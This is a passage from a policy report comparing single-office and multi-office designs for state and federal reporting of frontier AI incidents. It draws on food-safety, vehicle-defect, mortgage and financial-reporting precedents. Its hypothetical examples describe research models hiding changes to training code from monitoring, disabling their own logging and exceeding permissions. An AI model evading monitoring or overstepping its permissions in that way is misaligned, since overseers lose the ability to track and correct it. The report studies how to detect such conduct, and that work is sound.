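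The CDC paid for the research, and the states that uploaded more samples may also have had better health departments in other ways. Even if the true benefit were a tenth of the estimate, the network would still have been a bargain. *An economic evaluation of the Whole Genome Sequencing source tracking program* (Brown, Allard and colleagues, 2021) also found a benefit from a newer network run by the Food and Drug Administration, though this too was an agency studying its own program. Each additional 1,000 genetic samples in a public database was associated with about six fewer illnesses a year for each of three kinds of bacteria.

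PulseNet still has several recipients, however, because state laboratories receive their own samples and share the results. A later article, also titled *PulseNet*, attributes much of the network's success to a national database that every participant can search on demand, and notes that the laboratories use the same fingerprinting methods. This success is a good argument for pooling reports, but it doesn't show that developers should file with only one office.

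Faster recalls account for only about 7% of the illnesses that PulseNet is estimated to have prevented. The researchers attribute most of the rest to food companies becoming more careful, since health officials were now more likely to trace an outbreak back to them. That effect may not carry over to frontier AI, because AI developers report on themselves. PulseNet's evidence comes from sick patients, so a food company can't withhold it, but an AI developer that expected an office to trace a pattern back to it might report less.

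Frontier AI reports also contain nothing as specific as the DNA fingerprints that let PulseNet find a handful of matching cases among more than 75,000 samples a year. On a state incident form, filers give a short, plain description and don't have to name the model. Two reports that "a model removed changes from monitoring logs" could describe the same software flaw or be unrelated.

### Firestone tires and General Motors ignition switches

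A single office can also miss a pattern in evidence it already has. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) receives reports of dangerous vehicle defects from across the country. In July 1998, an analyst at the insurer State Farm told it about 21 failures of Firestone tires. NHTSA didn't open an investigation until May 2000, after a Houston television station reported on fatal crashes. Firestone announced a recall that August, and the agency eventually linked the tires to more than 200 deaths.

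Split reporting made this failure worse. Ford, whose Explorer was involved in many of the crashes, had begun replacing the tires in Saudi Arabia in 1999 and later did so in other countries. American law at the time didn't require Ford to tell NHTSA.

Congress responded by giving NHTSA more data. In 2000 it passed the TREAD Act, which created an early-warning program. Under the program, manufacturers report information on defects, injuries and deaths, and NHTSA uses it to identify defects, as Gailmard, Spence and colleagues explain in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. Manufacturers also had to start reporting foreign recalls.

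The agency had this program when it missed a defect in ignition switches made for General Motors (GM). In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other models, the key could slip out of position while the car was moving, which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. In 2007 an NHTSA official proposed an investigation into airbags that hadn't opened, citing 29 complaints and four fatal crashes. An agency panel decided the data showed no clear trend. NHTSA also had a Wisconsin State Patrol report that linked one such crash to the ignition switch, but its staff overlooked the link.

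GM didn't begin its recall until February 2014, and its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that inadequate data and analysis had undermined NHTSA's work on defects. GM was also to blame, since it had concealed the defect from the agency and paid $900 million to settle a criminal case.

In the calculation above, an office notices a pattern after three related reports, but NHTSA had 29 complaints and still didn't open an investigation. Its staff were looking for a problem with airbags, while the cause was in the ignition, so the complaints seemed less related than they were. An office could easily miss a pattern in AI incidents for the same reason. One company might report a failure of its logging software and another a model that exceeded its permissions, even though the same model behavior caused both.

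These are two of the agency's best-known failures, so we can't use them to estimate how often a single office misses a pattern. Sending the same complaints to three agencies might not have helped either, if all three had sorted them by the part that failed.

### What an office would need besides the reports

To find patterns, an office needs reports it can compare. For incidents, companies could use a common form to report which model was involved, what tools and permissions it had, which control it got around, and how the company found out. For internal-use summaries, companies would have to measure the same things. If one developer reports that its staff feel four times as productive, another reports what share of its code AI writes, and a third counts experiments per week, an office with all three summaries still can't tell whether the industry is speeding up. Charnock and colleagues propose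 questions that would help with this.

Reports can be more detailed without covering every odd thing a model does. Gailmard and colleagues warn that broad criteria can overwhelm an agency with low-priority reports. They recommend starting with mandatory reports of narrowly defined, severe events and accepting voluntary reports of lesser ones. That is sensible, but an office would then learn of small events like the visa applications only when a company chose to report them. Gailmard and colleagues also recommend cross-referencing where several agencies have an interest in AI incidents, so that a report to one agency is flagged for others it concerns.

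The office then needs people who can recognize that two differently worded reports describe the same failure. The volume is small enough for one or two analysts to read everything, if the office gives them access to both incident reports and internal-use summaries. The need-to-know rules seem to allow this, since analysts need to see the documents to compare them. LawAI says that California's emergency office and attorney general both need access to specialized expertise, and state offices will have to compete for it with the companies they oversee. Even the federal AI Safety Institute had a budget of only $10 million in 2024, according to Gailmard and colleagues.

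Finally, someone has to be able to act on what the analysts find. LawAI notes that Cal OES lacks clear power to make companies change their behavior, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless a company has broken the law. California could therefore recognize a dangerous pattern first but have to persuade someone else to deal with it. The suspension power in the FRONTIER Act would help only if the reports showed an imminent catastrophic risk, and three puzzling reports might not show one.

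A warning may be enough in many cases. Through a pilot program that began in 2022, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency notified more than 7,600 organizations about weaknesses in their systems, and Gailmard and colleagues report that this led to fixes for more than 3 million weaknesses. A state office that saw the same failure at three companies could similarly ask every other frontier developer to check whether its research models can switch off their own logging. The office couldn't safely forward the reports themselves, because the states' lists of outside recipients don't include private companies. But the state laws don't seem to prevent it from writing a warning in its own words without naming the three companies.

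## What can several recipients do that one cannot?

Several recipients can catch a warning that one office overlooks or ignores, provided they don't all fail for the same reason. But each extra copy also increases the risk of a leak.

### The theory of useful duplication

The classic defense of overlapping agencies is Martin Landau's *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). It opens with an emergency landing on a flight Landau took, in which the pilot landed safely by using other parts of the airliner to compensate for a rudder problem. Landau called an airliner "a very redundant system" and said this made it reliable. Administrative reformers, by contrast, wanted government organizations in which no two units overlapped, so every unit had to work perfectly, according to Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022).

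The political scientist Jonathan Bendor developed the idea in *Parallel Systems*. In an example that the blog Farnam Street quotes, a car has two separate brake circuits that each fail one time in ten. Both fail together one time in a hundred, and a third circuit would cut that to one in a thousand.

Suppose an office that reads frontier AI reports misses 30% of serious warnings. If a second office misses the same share but makes its mistakes independently, only 9% of serious warnings (0.3 × 0.3) get past both. With a third such office, 2.7% get past all three. A single office would have to eliminate more than nine-tenths of its errors to do as well, which is probably harder than adding two offices no better than the first.

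A second recipient can also expose a mistake. If Cal OES files a report without following up and New York's office calls the developer about the same event, the developer has a reason to reexamine the event. An office working alone may never find out that it misjudged a report.

### Errors that every office shares

These figures depend on the offices making independent mistakes. In 1982 a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash near Jakarta. It could have flown on fewer than four engines, but the ash stopped all four. The NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* gives the general rule that adding parts can't reduce the chance of failure below the chance of an event that disables them all.

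State offices that read frontier AI reports share several weaknesses. They will hire from the same small pool of experts, and they use the same definitions. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as apparently "an intentionally coordinated set". If a company's two-sentence description of an incident leaves out the alarming part, all three offices will receive the same incomplete description.

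Suppose 10% of serious warnings are so poorly described that no outsider could recognize them. An office that misses 30% of all serious warnings would then miss 22% of the recognizable ones. Three such offices would together miss 11% of all serious warnings, about four times the earlier figure, and adding more offices could not reduce the share below 10%.

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the nuclear security scholar Scott Sagan argued that extra safeguards can backfire, and warned against responding to terrorism by simply adding guards at nuclear sites. He described three ways this can go wrong. The first is a shared error like those above. The second is "social shirking", in which guards relax because they expect others to do the work. The third is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel better protected. For example, a developer might give a research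 model wider permissions because three governments had received its risk summary and none had objected, although none had read it closely.

The table adds shirking to the calculation. It assumes that once a second office receives the reports, each office becomes less careful and misses half of the recognizable warnings instead of 22%.

| Serious warnings that every office misses | One office | Two offices | Three offices |
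|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 30% | 9% | 2.7% |
| 10% of warnings are unrecognizable | 30% | 14.4% | 11% |
| The same, and offices rely on each other | 30% | 32.5% | 21.3% |

In the last row, adding a second office makes the system slightly worse. But this requires severe shirking, since each office on its own would now miss 55% of serious warnings. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simplified security force and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including shared error, but a simulation of guards is only weak evidence about officials reading reports.

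Unlike a brake circuit, an agency might work less hard when it has a backup. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, points out that earlier theorists couldn't study this problem because they treated an agency's behavior as fixed. Using a later model, Bils (2019), in *Policymaking with Multiple Agencies*, found that Congress gets better results from two agencies when they disagree strongly about policy. When they have similar views, each tends to leave the work to the other, and Congress may do better with one. In the model, disagreement also distorts the information that agencies share.

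If Bils is right, a federal office and a state office would make a better pair than two like-minded state offices. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the EU's AI Office, but the hack fell outside California's definition of an incident, which also suggests that differences between recipients matter more than their number. Harmonized rules make it easier to send the same report to more recipients, but they also make those recipients more likely to miss the same things.

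### Neglect, elections and capture

Staff shortages at different recipients are partly independent. A backlog at New York's new office wouldn't slow down California's office. But if neither office can hire someone who understands why hidden changes to training code are dangerous, sending a second copy of the report adds almost nothing.

A stronger reason to have both federal and state recipients is that an election can end one government's interest in the reports without affecting the other's. When President Trump revoked the Biden administration's reporting requirement in January 2025, no state law yet required similar reports. If one had, the state would have kept receiving them. Likewise, a federal office could keep reading reports after a governor lost interest. The three states are less reliable backups for each other, because Democratic governors signed all three laws and might face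 similar political pressures.

A regulator can also come to serve the companies it oversees, which is called regulatory capture. Each government has some reason to be lenient with AI developers. California collects a lot of tax from technology companies and their employees, New York and Illinois will charge developers fees to fund their programs, and the federal government wants AI for defense. The governments depend on developers in different ways, so a company that could persuade one to overlook a problem might not persuade the others. Fees are probably the smallest concern, because a developer that operates in New York and Illinois can't avoid them by choosing a friendlier state office.

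Finally, an office may understand a report and decide to do nothing. A second office can correct this only if it has some power of its own. LawAI found that no federal authority had established jurisdiction over the catastrophic risks that employees can report under SB 53.

Suppose a federal office ignored a report about the model that hid its changes to training code. Cal OES could alert the governor and the legislature, and New York's office could use its rulemaking power to require follow-up reports. Neither office clearly has the power to make the company stop using the model, so for now the main benefit of a second recipient is that more officials can warn others.

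### National banks after 2004

Mortgage lending offers a partial test of what happens when a federal regulator displaces the states. Starting in 1999, states passed laws against predatory lending, many of which restricted penalties for early repayment, large final payments, and loans made without checking that the borrower could repay. In February 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, exempted those banks and their subsidiaries from most of these laws. Independent mortgage companies still had to obey them.

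Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2010), in *The Preemption Effect*, used this split to study about 1.1 million nonprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers or with weaker paperwork) from 2002 to 2006. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008.

The researchers used national-bank loans in states without strong laws as their baseline. They calculated the relative odds of default in states with strong laws, separately for national banks and independent companies, and adjusted for factors such as credit scores and house prices. Lending was getting riskier everywhere, so they divided the change for national banks after 2004 by the change for independent companies. Any remaining increase was their estimate of the effect of preemption.

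The clearest effect was on fixed-rate refinancing. Before preemption, the odds of default on a national-bank loan were 35% lower in states with strong laws than in states without them. Afterward they were only 14% lower. The odds in states with strong laws therefore rose by about 32% relative to the other states, or 20% after the adjustment for independent companies. If 12% of such loans would otherwise have defaulted, a 20% rise in the odds would increase that share to about 14%.

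National banks also started making more fixed-rate refinancing loans with risky features in these states. The relative odds of such a loan rose by about 50%, compared with 18% for independent companies.

The estimated effect of preemption was close to zero for adjustable-rate refinancing, and national banks did no worse than independent companies in home-purchase lending. The researchers suggest this is because most state laws were stricter about refinancing. That could explain the home-purchase result, but not the near-zero effect on adjustable-rate refinancing.

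The study is also limited to loans that lenders had packaged and sold to investors, and it leaves out those that had ended before December 2006. It assumes that the gap in default risk between the two groups of lenders would have stayed constant without the ruling. Some banks, including JPMorgan Chase and HSBC, switched to national charters after the ruling, so part of the change may reflect new companies joining the national group. Ding and colleagues call their results "compelling support" for a federal floor, which seems too strong when only one of four loan types shows a clear effect.

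John Dugan, who then headed the OCC, defended preemption before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. In *Statement of John C. Dugan* (2010), he said that lenders subject to state authority made 72% of nonprime loans between 2005 and 2007, while national banks and their subsidiaries made 12.1%. About 22% of the national banks' nonprime loans entered foreclosure, compared with 25.7% across the market. He also argued that if preemption had caused the crisis, banking groups would have moved their subprime lending into their national banks. Several, including Citigroup and Wells Fargo, did most of it through affiliates subject to state law.

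Critics counted differently. McCoy (2009) told Congress that banks, thrifts and their affiliates, all of which had federal regulators, made about 54% of higher-priced home loans in 2006 and 79.6% in 2007. Many of those lenders also answered to a state, so Dugan counted them as subject to state authority. An American Banker opinion article, *Dugan Is Wrong About Blame for Crisis*, said that most of the money behind subprime and similar loans came from securities firms, federal thrifts and the biggest national banks. Dugan's statement put national banks' credit lines to subprime lenders at about $33 billion in late 2006, in a market of more than $200 billion. But that figure left out other types of funding, as well as thrifts and securities firms.

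Dugan was probably right that preemption was not a main cause of the crisis. A 20% rise in the odds of default on one type of loan, from lenders with about an eighth of the market, is too small to explain the crisis. But that doesn't refute Ding and colleagues, who asked whether preempted lenders took more risks than they otherwise would have.

His figures also show that state supervision often failed, but they are weak evidence about the effect of having two supervisors, because only the states supervised independent mortgage companies.

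The mortgage study is only loosely comparable to AI, because the OCC removed rules about which loans a bank could make, whereas the frontier laws mostly require companies to report. The study is therefore more relevant to whether states should keep their own rules than to whether a second office should receive the same report. It would also be hard to repeat for AI. If Congress displaced state law for every frontier developer at once, researchers would have no group still under state law for comparison.

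### Leaks and theft

Sending reports to several offices makes it more likely that at least one will notice a warning, but also that at least one will leak a secret. Suppose each office independently has a 2% chance of leaking a company's filings in a given year. With three offices, the chance of at least one leak is about 6%. If 50 state attorneys general held copies, as the FRONTIER Act's opt-in might allow, it would be about 64%.

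The 2% is an assumption, but governments do leak confidential filings. California officials leaked some of the donor lists in the charity case that the Supreme Court decided in 2021.

The case for each additional office also gets weaker, because the benefit shrinks while the total risk of a leak keeps growing. In the table's second row, a second office reduces missed warnings by about 16 percentage points, and a third by only three more. If each office has a 2% chance of leaking, the third adds almost as much risk as the second. This doesn't rule out a third office, since a leak may do much less harm than a missed warning.

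The harm from a leak depends on what the report contains. A two-sentence incident report might embarrass a company without helping a competitor much. The detailed internal-use summaries that would be most useful to a regulator are also the most dangerous to copy, because they could reveal how much research the company has automated, which unreleased models are worth stealing, and how the company monitors them.

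Current law gives these documents some protection. Under the text the California Legislature passed, Cal OES must limit who can read internal-use summaries and take "all necessary precautions" to protect them from unauthorized access. The duty to take precautions doesn't cover incident reports. Both kinds of document are exempt from public records requests, so a competitor can't get a copy by asking for one. But the exemption doesn't stop a hacker or a dishonest official, and it might not stop a court from ordering disclosure in a lawsuit.

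SB 53 doesn't specify technical security standards for the state's files. It lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from documents they publish, but that clause doesn't cover reports they file confidentially. A company worried about theft can write a vaguer summary, since the law doesn't prescribe the level of detail.

### Guarded reports

Fear of enforcement gives companies another reason to be vague. A company that sends every office the same report has to word it for the recipient most likely to use it against the company. Among the state recipients, that is probably Illinois's attorney general, who receives incident reports directly and can sue. Companies might be more candid with Cal OES if it were the only recipient, although California's attorney general can sue too.

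The state penalties alone may not make companies much more guarded. A company that broke all three state laws for the first time over one incident would face at most $3 million in fines, assuming one violation in each state. New York's law also creates no private right to sue, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. Lawyers would probably worry more that a candid report could become evidence in a different lawsuit, or that New York's office could forward it to Brussels, where fines are far higher.

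Nobody appears to have measured whether extra recipients make AI companies less candid. OpenAI seems to have interpreted its duty to report to the EU's AI Office narrowly, but a single powerful regulator could cause that. The size of the possible penalty may matter more than the number of recipients. American pilots, for example, can report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which has no power to fine them.

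Having several recipients can also make it riskier for a company to mislead any one of them. If a company told California that the risk from internal use was low and gave the AI Office a more worrying account of the same model, officials who compared the two could ask why they differed. The company would avoid that risk if it sent every recipient the same text, or if officials never compared what they received.

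## How can one filing serve several governments?

A company can file once and satisfy several governments if the office that receives the report forwards it or gives the others access, or if the others accept a report made elsewhere. American regulators already do this for pollution data, securities offerings and suspicious bank transactions, which companies report on a schedule or within weeks of an event. Shared filing has a much worse record for urgent reports. The United States has spent more than four years setting up a single federal channel for reporting cyberattacks, the EU has been negotiating its own since late 2025, and neither is in operation. A shared system for quarterly internal-use summaries should therefore be easier to build than one for 72-hour incident reports.

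| Arrangement | Who files | Where the report goes | Who may read it | Who may enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory | Factories, mines, power plants and similar sites | The federal agency and the state | Anyone | The federal agency; citizens and states can also sue |
| Notices of private securities offerings | Companies raising money | The federal regulator and most states where they sell | Anyone | The federal regulator; states, over fraud and missing notices |
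| Suspicious-activity reports | Banks and other financial firms | One federal bureau | Approved federal, state and local officials | Federal regulators; state bank regulators under their own laws |
| 2022 cyber incident law (not yet in force for companies) | Operators of critical infrastructure | One federal agency | Federal agencies | The federal agency, by subpoena, and the Justice Department |
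| EU single entry point (proposed) | Companies with duties under five EU laws | A portal that forwards reports | The authorities that each law names | The same authorities |
| State data-breach notices | Companies that lose personal data | Affected residents and, often, each state's attorney general | The recipients; some states publish them | Mostly state attorneys general |

### Pollution reports

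A 1986 federal law requires more than 20,000 facilities to report each year to both the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and their state on the toxic chemicals they release. A facility can now submit a single form through the EPA's online system, which also sends it to the state if the state has joined the EPA's data exchange. Otherwise, the facility has to send the state a copy itself.

The state's right to the report comes from the statute, and the exchange only delivers the report. If the EPA shut the exchange down, facilities would still have to send the states their reports. States may also require more information than the federal form covers. Massachusetts, for example, makes companies report how much of each chemical they use as well as how much they release.

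A state that relies on a federal form can lose information when federal officials shorten the form. In December 2006 the EPA let more facilities use a short version that leaves out the quantities released. GAO estimated that these details could disappear from more than 22,000 of nearly 90,000 reports, while the average facility would save less than $900. Twelve states sued, and Congress restored the old rule in 2009. A state AI office that used a federal form would run the same risk unless state law specified the minimum contents.

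Sharing a filing also spreads its errors. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the emissions that facilities had reported with readings from the EPA's air monitors. Some large reported reductions did not appear in the readings, and the reported figures for lead and nitric acid looked especially doubtful. Every office that received those forms had the same wrong numbers. The EPA could check them against its monitors, but an AI office would have to rely on auditors and whistleblowers.

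In emergencies, Congress still requires a separate notice to each recipient. A facility with a dangerous leak must immediately notify state and local emergency bodies, and for many chemicals another law also requires it to call a federal center.

### Securities offerings since 1996

Before 1996, a company selling securities across the country might have to register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and with every state where it found buyers. Some states could refuse an offering they considered unfair to investors. In 1996, Congress ended state registration for securities listed on the major exchanges, mutual funds, and many private offerings, which companies sell mainly to wealthy investors.

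States can still prosecute fraud. For mutual funds and private offerings, they can also require a fee and a copy of what the company files with the SEC, and can halt sales within their borders if the company doesn't comply. These "notice filings" let a state see who is selling what, but the state can't reject the offering on its merits.

A company making a private offering files a short form with the SEC within 15 days of its first sale, then notifies most of the states where it has buyers. Since December 2014, state regulators have run a joint website that sends the form and fees to many states at once. They built it without the SEC, which suggests that states could build a common portal for AI reports while Congress debates preemption.

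SEC economists estimated that companies may fail to file the form for as many as 10% of these offerings. A company that doesn't file keeps its exemption from registration, so it risks little. State regulators have also named private offerings as a leading source of their fraud cases. This doesn't prove that preemption increased fraud, because lightly regulated sales of risky investments would probably attract fraud however state and federal regulators divided authority.

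The useful precedent for frontier AI is that Congress replaced most of the states' rules but still let states ask for a copy of the document. The FRONTIER Act could do the same with one sentence in its preemption clause. State offices would then have a right to the reports that doesn't depend on federal regulations about the opt-in.

### Suspicious-activity reports

Until 1996, banks that suspected a crime sent forms to their regulator and to several law enforcement offices. Since then they have sent one report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury Department, usually within 30 days of detecting the suspicious activity. FinCEN gives state police, prosecutors and bank regulators access under written agreements, and many of them can search the database directly. The law protects banks from being sued over what they report and makes it a crime to tip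 off the customer.

The system helps investigators. GAO estimated that 72% of the investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal law enforcement agencies had used bank reports between 2015 and 2018. The figure includes other reports that banks send to FinCEN, such as those on large cash transactions. But few local police departments had direct access.

FinCEN also collects many reports that nobody seems to need. It received about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in fiscal year 2023. In a Bank Policy Institute survey of 19 banks, the median bank said about 4% of its reports had led to a follow-up from law enforcement. Officials can search the database without contacting the bank, so the true rate of use is higher. But banks can be penalized for failing to report and risk almost nothing by reporting too much, so they have good reason to report anything doubtful. Frontier AI is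 unlikely to have this problem soon, since a handful of developers would send perhaps 20 internal-use summaries a year.

Theft from a central file is a more relevant worry. Starting in 2017, Natalie Edwards, a senior FinCEN official, passed thousands of confidential documents to a BuzzFeed News reporter. In 2020 an international group of journalists published stories based on more than 2,100 suspicious-activity reports, covering over $2 trillion in transactions. A court sentenced Edwards to six months in prison. The leak from this one office exposed reports about banks all over the world, and a central AI office would similarly hold an account of the unreleased models at every leading laboratory.

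### The 2022 cyber incident law

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed a rule that would require companies in critical industries to report cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The rule would carry out the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in March 2022.

A company doesn't have to report to CISA if it must already report "substantially similar" information to another federal agency within a similar time. The exception applies only once CISA and the other agency have signed an agreement and set up a way to share the reports. This is a careful deeming provision because CISA still gets the information from the other agency.

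The exception doesn't cover state filings, so a company that reports to California or New York would still have to report to CISA, and filing with CISA doesn't remove any state duty. But the act gives states a reason to accept CISA filings. A state may take regulatory action against a company using information it got solely from the company's CISA report only if the state lets companies meet its own reporting duty by filing with CISA. A state that allows this saves companies a filing and gains a report it can use. An AI law could copy this rule, which would be a good answer to companies that fear sharing will multiply their legal risk.

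None of it has started. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline to finish the rule. Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025) gave May 2026 as the new target, and by July 2026 the target had slipped to September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still pending on November 10, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). For now, only civilian federal agencies have to report to CISA.

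The delay comes partly from the overlapping reporting requirements that the law was meant to address. Mondaq's *CISA reopens comment opportunity on cyber incident reporting requirements* (2026) reports that companies complained the proposed rule did little to align with other federal requirements. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule with existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Two days later, Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) reported that GAO's latest expert panel had again heard that one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition.

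If CISA's final rule resembles its proposal, which would cover most large companies in the information technology sector, a developer would probably have to report to CISA within 72 hours if hackers stole a frontier model's weights. If the FRONTIER Act had also passed, the developer would have to file a report with the Commerce Department within 72 hours too, though an agreement between Commerce and CISA could let it file a single report. California could not use CISA's rule under the state's deeming provision, because the rule covers cyberattacks in general rather than catastrophic risk from AI.

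### Europe's proposed single entry point

The European Commission proposed a more ambitious system in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. A company would submit one notice through a portal, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would pass it to every authority entitled to see it. The Commission calls the principle "report once, share many". Companies could also retrieve an earlier notice and add to it, according to Slaughter and May's *EU proposes single entry point for cyber incident reporting*.

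The portal would accept reports under five laws, which cover network security, personal data, the computer systems of financial firms, electronic identification, and the resilience of critical services. The AI Act is not one of them. Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification* describes AI incident reporting as "not yet included", and the industry association DIGITALEUROPE asks lawmakers to add it in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026). If attackers stole both personal data and model weights from a developer's systems, the company could report the data breach through the portal but would still have to report to the AI Office separately.

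Under the Commission's proposal, the portal would reduce duplicate filing, but companies would still have to follow each law's own triggers and deadlines. DIGITALEUROPE wants a single template and a common deadline of about 72 hours, with the clock starting only once the company has confirmed an incident. The template is a good idea, but starting the clock at confirmation would be a bad rule for AI because a company could postpone its report by taking longer to investigate.

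Six governments opposed the portal altogether. In a paper circulated as the Council of the EU's *Non paper* (2026), France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden argued that:

- a central store of incident information from 27 countries would be a dangerous target;
- an outage at one service could disrupt reporting everywhere;
- companies already trust their national cybersecurity teams, which help victims as well as taking reports;
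- most companies operate in only one or a few countries and would gain little.

They wanted governments to align deadlines, templates and definitions first. ENISA would only run a website explaining where to report, and would not store reports. EU data protection authorities were more favorable, supporting a single entry point for personal data breaches but stressing that it would need strong security, according to CENTR's *EU policy update March 2026* (2026).

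The governments largely got what they wanted in the Council, where member states negotiate EU laws. On October 21, the member states agreed on a position, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their position would replace the EU portal with a national entry point in each country and an EU information point, as The Brussels Times reported in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament can begin only once Parliament has its own position, which it did not have in late October. Even if the Commission's version prevailed, the portal would take at least 18 months to start after the law passed, and possibly 24. If the law passed in June 2027, the portal could start in December 2028 at the earliest.

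The six governments' objections about security and outages also apply to frontier AI. Their argument about national teams is much weaker there, because the main European recipient of frontier AI reports is already a central body, the AI Office in Brussels, and it would be odd to send those reports through twenty-seven national entry points.

### Data-breach notices without coordination

All 50 states require companies to notify people when they lose those people's personal data. California's law took effect first, in 2003, and Alabama was the last state to pass one, in 2018. The duty depends on where the affected people live, so a company with customers nationwide may have to comply with every state's law after one breach. The states have no common form and no general rule that one state's notice satisfies another's.

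Small differences between state data breach laws make a single notice impossible. California requires the letter to residents to explain what happened, while Massachusetts forbids it from describing the nature of the breach. Florida and Texas both require companies to notify the state within 30 days, but Florida's rule applies at 500 affected residents and Texas's at 250. Lawyers keep charts of these rules, and after a large breach a company pays them to go through the chart line by line.

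State data breach notification laws seem to reduce identity theft. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti compared states that adopted them at different times and estimated an average reduction of about 6%. That estimate measures the effect of requiring notices, not of having a separate law in each state, and a uniform system might have achieved the same reduction at lower cost.

An early data breach case is a good argument for letting states act separately. In the fall of 2004, the data broker ChoicePoint discovered that criminals had bought personal records from it by posing as businesses. In February 2005, it notified only about 35,000 Californians, because no other state had a notice law in force. Attorneys general in other states protested, and the company notified roughly 110,000 more people. If Congress had preempted California's law in 2004 without replacing it, the public might have learned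 of the breach much later.

The three frontier AI laws are far less fragmented than breach laws, with almost identical definitions and only four recipients. But breach laws also began with states copying California, and they diverged as legislatures amended them, with nobody responsible for keeping them aligned.

### Five designs for frontier AI

The scores below run from 1 (poor) to 5 (good). They are judgments based on the examples above, and a reasonable person could score most of them a point higher or lower.

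A high "Effort" score means little work is left for the developer. "Completeness" is how much of the required reporting each interested office would see. "Resilience" is whether another office could still act if one stopped reading reports or lost its authority. "Security" depends on how many places hold a sensitive copy and how well they can control access.

| Design | Closest example | Effort | Completeness | Resilience | Security | Total |
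|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive federal receipt | None of the working systems above | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Federal receipt with state access | Suspicious-activity reports | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| A common form sent to every recipient | Toxics Release Inventory | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 16 |
| Deeming with a required copy to the state | New York's deeming provision | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 13 |
| A shared service run by several states | Securities regulators' joint website | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 13 |

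Filing only with the federal government is the simplest design, but it is also the only one in which no other government has the report if the federal recipient fails. It isn't completely secure either, because one insider can take a great deal from a single office, as FinCEN found.

The value of state access depends on who controls it. State officials can search FinCEN's files because FinCEN lets them. The U.S. House bill is somewhat better because it would write the opt-in into law, but federal officials would still decide how reports reach the states. The bill would also require the Under Secretary to publish a list of registered large developers. A state could use the list to check whether it had seen a summary from each developer, but the list would not give it any missing summaries.

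A common form is the best option overall because each government keeps its own legal right to the report while the developer writes only one. Its weakness is security. The form would also work better with standard categories. CISA's revised cyber form, introduced in November, uses a published vocabulary for attackers' behavior, and Mascellino reports that CISA expects the better data to help it connect incidents that would otherwise look separate. An AI form could likewise use a published vocabulary for the controls that a model evaded.

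Deeming with a copy gives the states nearly as much as a common form. It scores lower on effort because the developer has to study a federal standard, declare that it will comply, and accept state liability if it doesn't. It scores lower on resilience because the copies stop if the federal standard disappears, at least until the state duty revives. Under New York's version, the developer must also still file internal-use summaries.

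In a shared state service, the states would run one portal and one team of analysts. This would go further than the securities website, which only delivers filings. A joint team would let three states hire a few good specialists together instead of competing for them, and a change of president wouldn't affect it. But an outage or a bad hire would affect every member at once, and the federal government would see nothing unless it joined. States can often set up such bodies without Congress's consent. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that an agreement between states needs that consent only if it increases their power at the expense of federal authority. The need-to-know rules in California and Illinois are a more immediate obstacle, since a joint analyst might not count as the state's own staff.

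The totals give all four qualities equal weight, though some may matter more than others. If security counted double, the common form would still come first, with 18 points against 17 for federal receipt with state access. If it counted triple, those two and exclusive federal receipt would all tie at 20. Someone who thinks a leaked summary could help a rival government steal a dangerous model might well give security that much weight, but someone more worried about a federal office ignoring its reports would not.

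California, New York and Illinois could probably agree on a common form for internal-use summaries without new legislation, because their laws describe the document in almost the same words and let the offices choose the submission method. Every other design, except a simple state portal, needs Congress or a federal agency to act first.

### One summary under two designs

Suppose Congress has required developers to file internal-use summaries, and a large developer finishes one on March 30, 2027. In the summary, the company reports that a research model writes most of the company's training code and hid some changes from the monitoring system in February. The company concludes that the overall risk is low because it has since repaired the monitoring.

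Under federal receipt with state access, the company uploads the summary to a federal portal and has nothing else to file. A federal analyst must read it, but the House bill sets no deadline for that review. If the federal office releases reports to the states only after reviewing them, and is backlogged until June 15, an official in California first sees the summary 11 weeks after the company filed it. The official finds February's incident report in the same federal files and notices that the repair fixed the logs, but neither document explains why the model hid the changes. The official can ask the federal office to follow up. If it declines, California has only the powers that Congress left it.

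With a common form, the company still uploads the summary once, but the portal sends separate copies to the federal office, California's emergency office, New York's DIGIT and the Illinois agency. Each gets a dated receipt. The form asks for the reference numbers of any incident reports from the same quarter, so all four offices can match the summary with February's report in minutes. California's office gets to its copy on April 20 and calls the company that day. New York sees the same gap and uses its rulemaking power to propose that future summaries explain a model's apparent motive as well as the repair.

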